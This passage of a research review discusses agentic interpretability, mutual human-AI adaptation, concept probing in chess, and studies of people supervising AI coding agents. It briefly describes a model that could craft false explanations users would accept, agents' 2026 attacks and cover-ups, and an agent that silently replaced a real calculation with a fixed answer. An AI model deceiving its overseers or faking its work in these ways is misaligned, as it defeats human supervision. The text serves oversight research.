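All of these displays leave the interpretation to the user. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should help. In agentic interpretability, the model explains itself over a conversation of many turns. It tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to improve their understanding of the model, much as a good teacher judges when a pupil is ready for the next step.

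In a hypothetical chess example, a model could detect that a grandmaster understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans, design puzzles for that gap, and answer questions about them. It might also introduce a word for an idea that human players haven't named. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, which comes closest to testing this proposal. But the grandmasters had no conversation with the program, so the study tested the value of well-chosen examples, not of a model that adapts its teaching.

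Kim and colleagues concede that their approach is unsuitable for high-stakes work with a model that may be deceptive, and they recommend methods that inspect the model directly instead. A cooperative conversation can leave out important behaviours, and the user has no independent way to notice what is missing. The approach may also make deception easier, because a model that can identify exactly what a user doesn't understand can also predict which false explanation the user would accept.

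They do suggest combining the two approaches in what they call open-model surgery. Researchers would suppress or amplify parts of the model while asking it to explain what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk with an awake patient during an operation. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with interventions it didn't choose. But in experiments with injected concepts, models could sometimes tell that something had been altered and often made up what it was, so a contradiction between the model's account and the intervention might be an honest mistake.

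When the proposal appeared in June 2025, Kim and colleagues saw a window of opportunity because the most advanced models did not consistently show severe and overt deception. The attacks and attempted cover-ups of 2026 make it harder to assume this of agents with wide access. The assumption may still hold for many teaching tasks, especially where the learner can check the answer, as in chess or programming.

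Success is also difficult to measure because each participant's replies affect the model's later responses, so no two participants receive the same explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people in some experiments, but they say that results on a real task, such as how quickly someone debugs a model, remain critical. They propose a research programme but do not report a trial.

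### When both sides adapt

Other researchers go further and want people and AI systems to adapt to each other. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) builds on Shen and colleagues' idea of bidirectional alignment, which means both fitting AI systems to human goals and helping people understand and work with AI systems. It proposes that the person and the AI system each state their purpose, evidence, assumptions and conclusions in a shared format, so that a user could reject one assumption rather than the whole answer. The proposal is a conversation design that doesn't use activations, and Dasgupta and colleagues have not tested it with people.

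In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) ran an experiment on mutual adaptation. An AI had to cross an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles but could see only the nine squares around it. Its partner saw the whole map and sent short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. When both learned to adjust their messages, the pair reached the goal 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

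The partner in this experiment was another neural network, which Li and Song call a human surrogate. They trained it together with the AI, added random noise to imitate human error, and used a mathematical penalty, which can't be applied to people, to stop it from changing its habits too fast. The version with mutual adaptation also had an extra network that guided the partner, so the gain may not come from adaptation alone. The result shows that two networks can develop a useful code for a small task, but it is no evidence that a person and an AI would.

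Li and Song's system also has a component that translates between the two partners' internal representations. This is an example of representational alignment, the attempt to make two minds or machines organise their concepts in similar ways. Researchers can measure the mismatch between two networks directly, but when one partner is a person they have to infer it, for example from which things the person judges to be similar.

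Chess offers some evidence on how closely a capable model's concepts resemble human ones without such help. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. The researchers favour the interpretation that the model drifts towards representations foreign to human players, but the deeper layers might also just discard information once the model has used it to choose a move. If the researchers are right, tools that look for concepts people already have will miss part of what makes such a model strong. Schut and colleagues' search doesn't have this limitation because it started from AlphaZero's preferences.

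### People who supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Internal readings might help here by showing supervisors which step to check. A probe might, for example, have flagged the moment when an agent replaced a real calculation with a fixed answer. But the AI investigators in AuditBench often failed to use good evidence from internal tools, and people may do no better. A display that flags nothing could even make supervision worse, because a supervisor might conclude that there is no need to keep checking.

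Research on other kinds of assistance gives reason for caution. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which agents did better with human help than by themselves. Both findings can hold for the same pair. If a person alone gets 80% of cases right, an agent alone 60% and the two together 70%, the person has helped the agent but would have done better without it.

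Explanations do not reliably help people outperform an AI system or catch its errors. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinical experts marked events in patients' recordings with the help of an AI system. The teams typically did no better than the AI alone on individual events, and some experts accepted its false alarms. But teams that used a transparent version of the system to check finished work often beat the AI on the total number of events, which matters for diagnosis. The timing of explanations may therefore matter as much as their content.

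Humans and AI agents can also introduce errors into each other's work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted who made and who caught each error when a person and several AI agents ran experiments together. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of all errors. The human caught 12% of the other agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third, but also supplied a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, both of which the lead agent corrected. The researchers based their counts on a record of visible events, not on activations. This method would suit a trial of internal readings well because it measures the whole team's errors.

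### The missing trial

A limited literature search found no trial in which people supervised an AI agent on long tasks, some with readings of its internal activity and some without, and researchers compared the errors they caught and the quality of the finished work. The search may have missed one. Without such a trial, the claim that internal methods prepare people for deeper collaboration rests on evidence about models and on studies of people doing other things.

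A good design would have four groups. The first would see only the agent's transcript and files. The second would also get warnings from a language model that had read the transcript, and the third would instead get warnings from a probe on the agent's activations. The fourth would get warnings at randomly chosen steps, because even an uninformative warning may make people look harder. Some tasks would contain no defects. The researchers would count the defects people caught and the sound work they wrongly rejected, and record the time they spent.

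Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose supervisors with only the transcript catch 40% of defects, and internal readings raise this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 people in each group if everyone reviewed one defect. With four groups and one day per person, that comes to 680 working days. Having each person review several short tasks would cut the cost, but defects that build up over a day of work might not appear.
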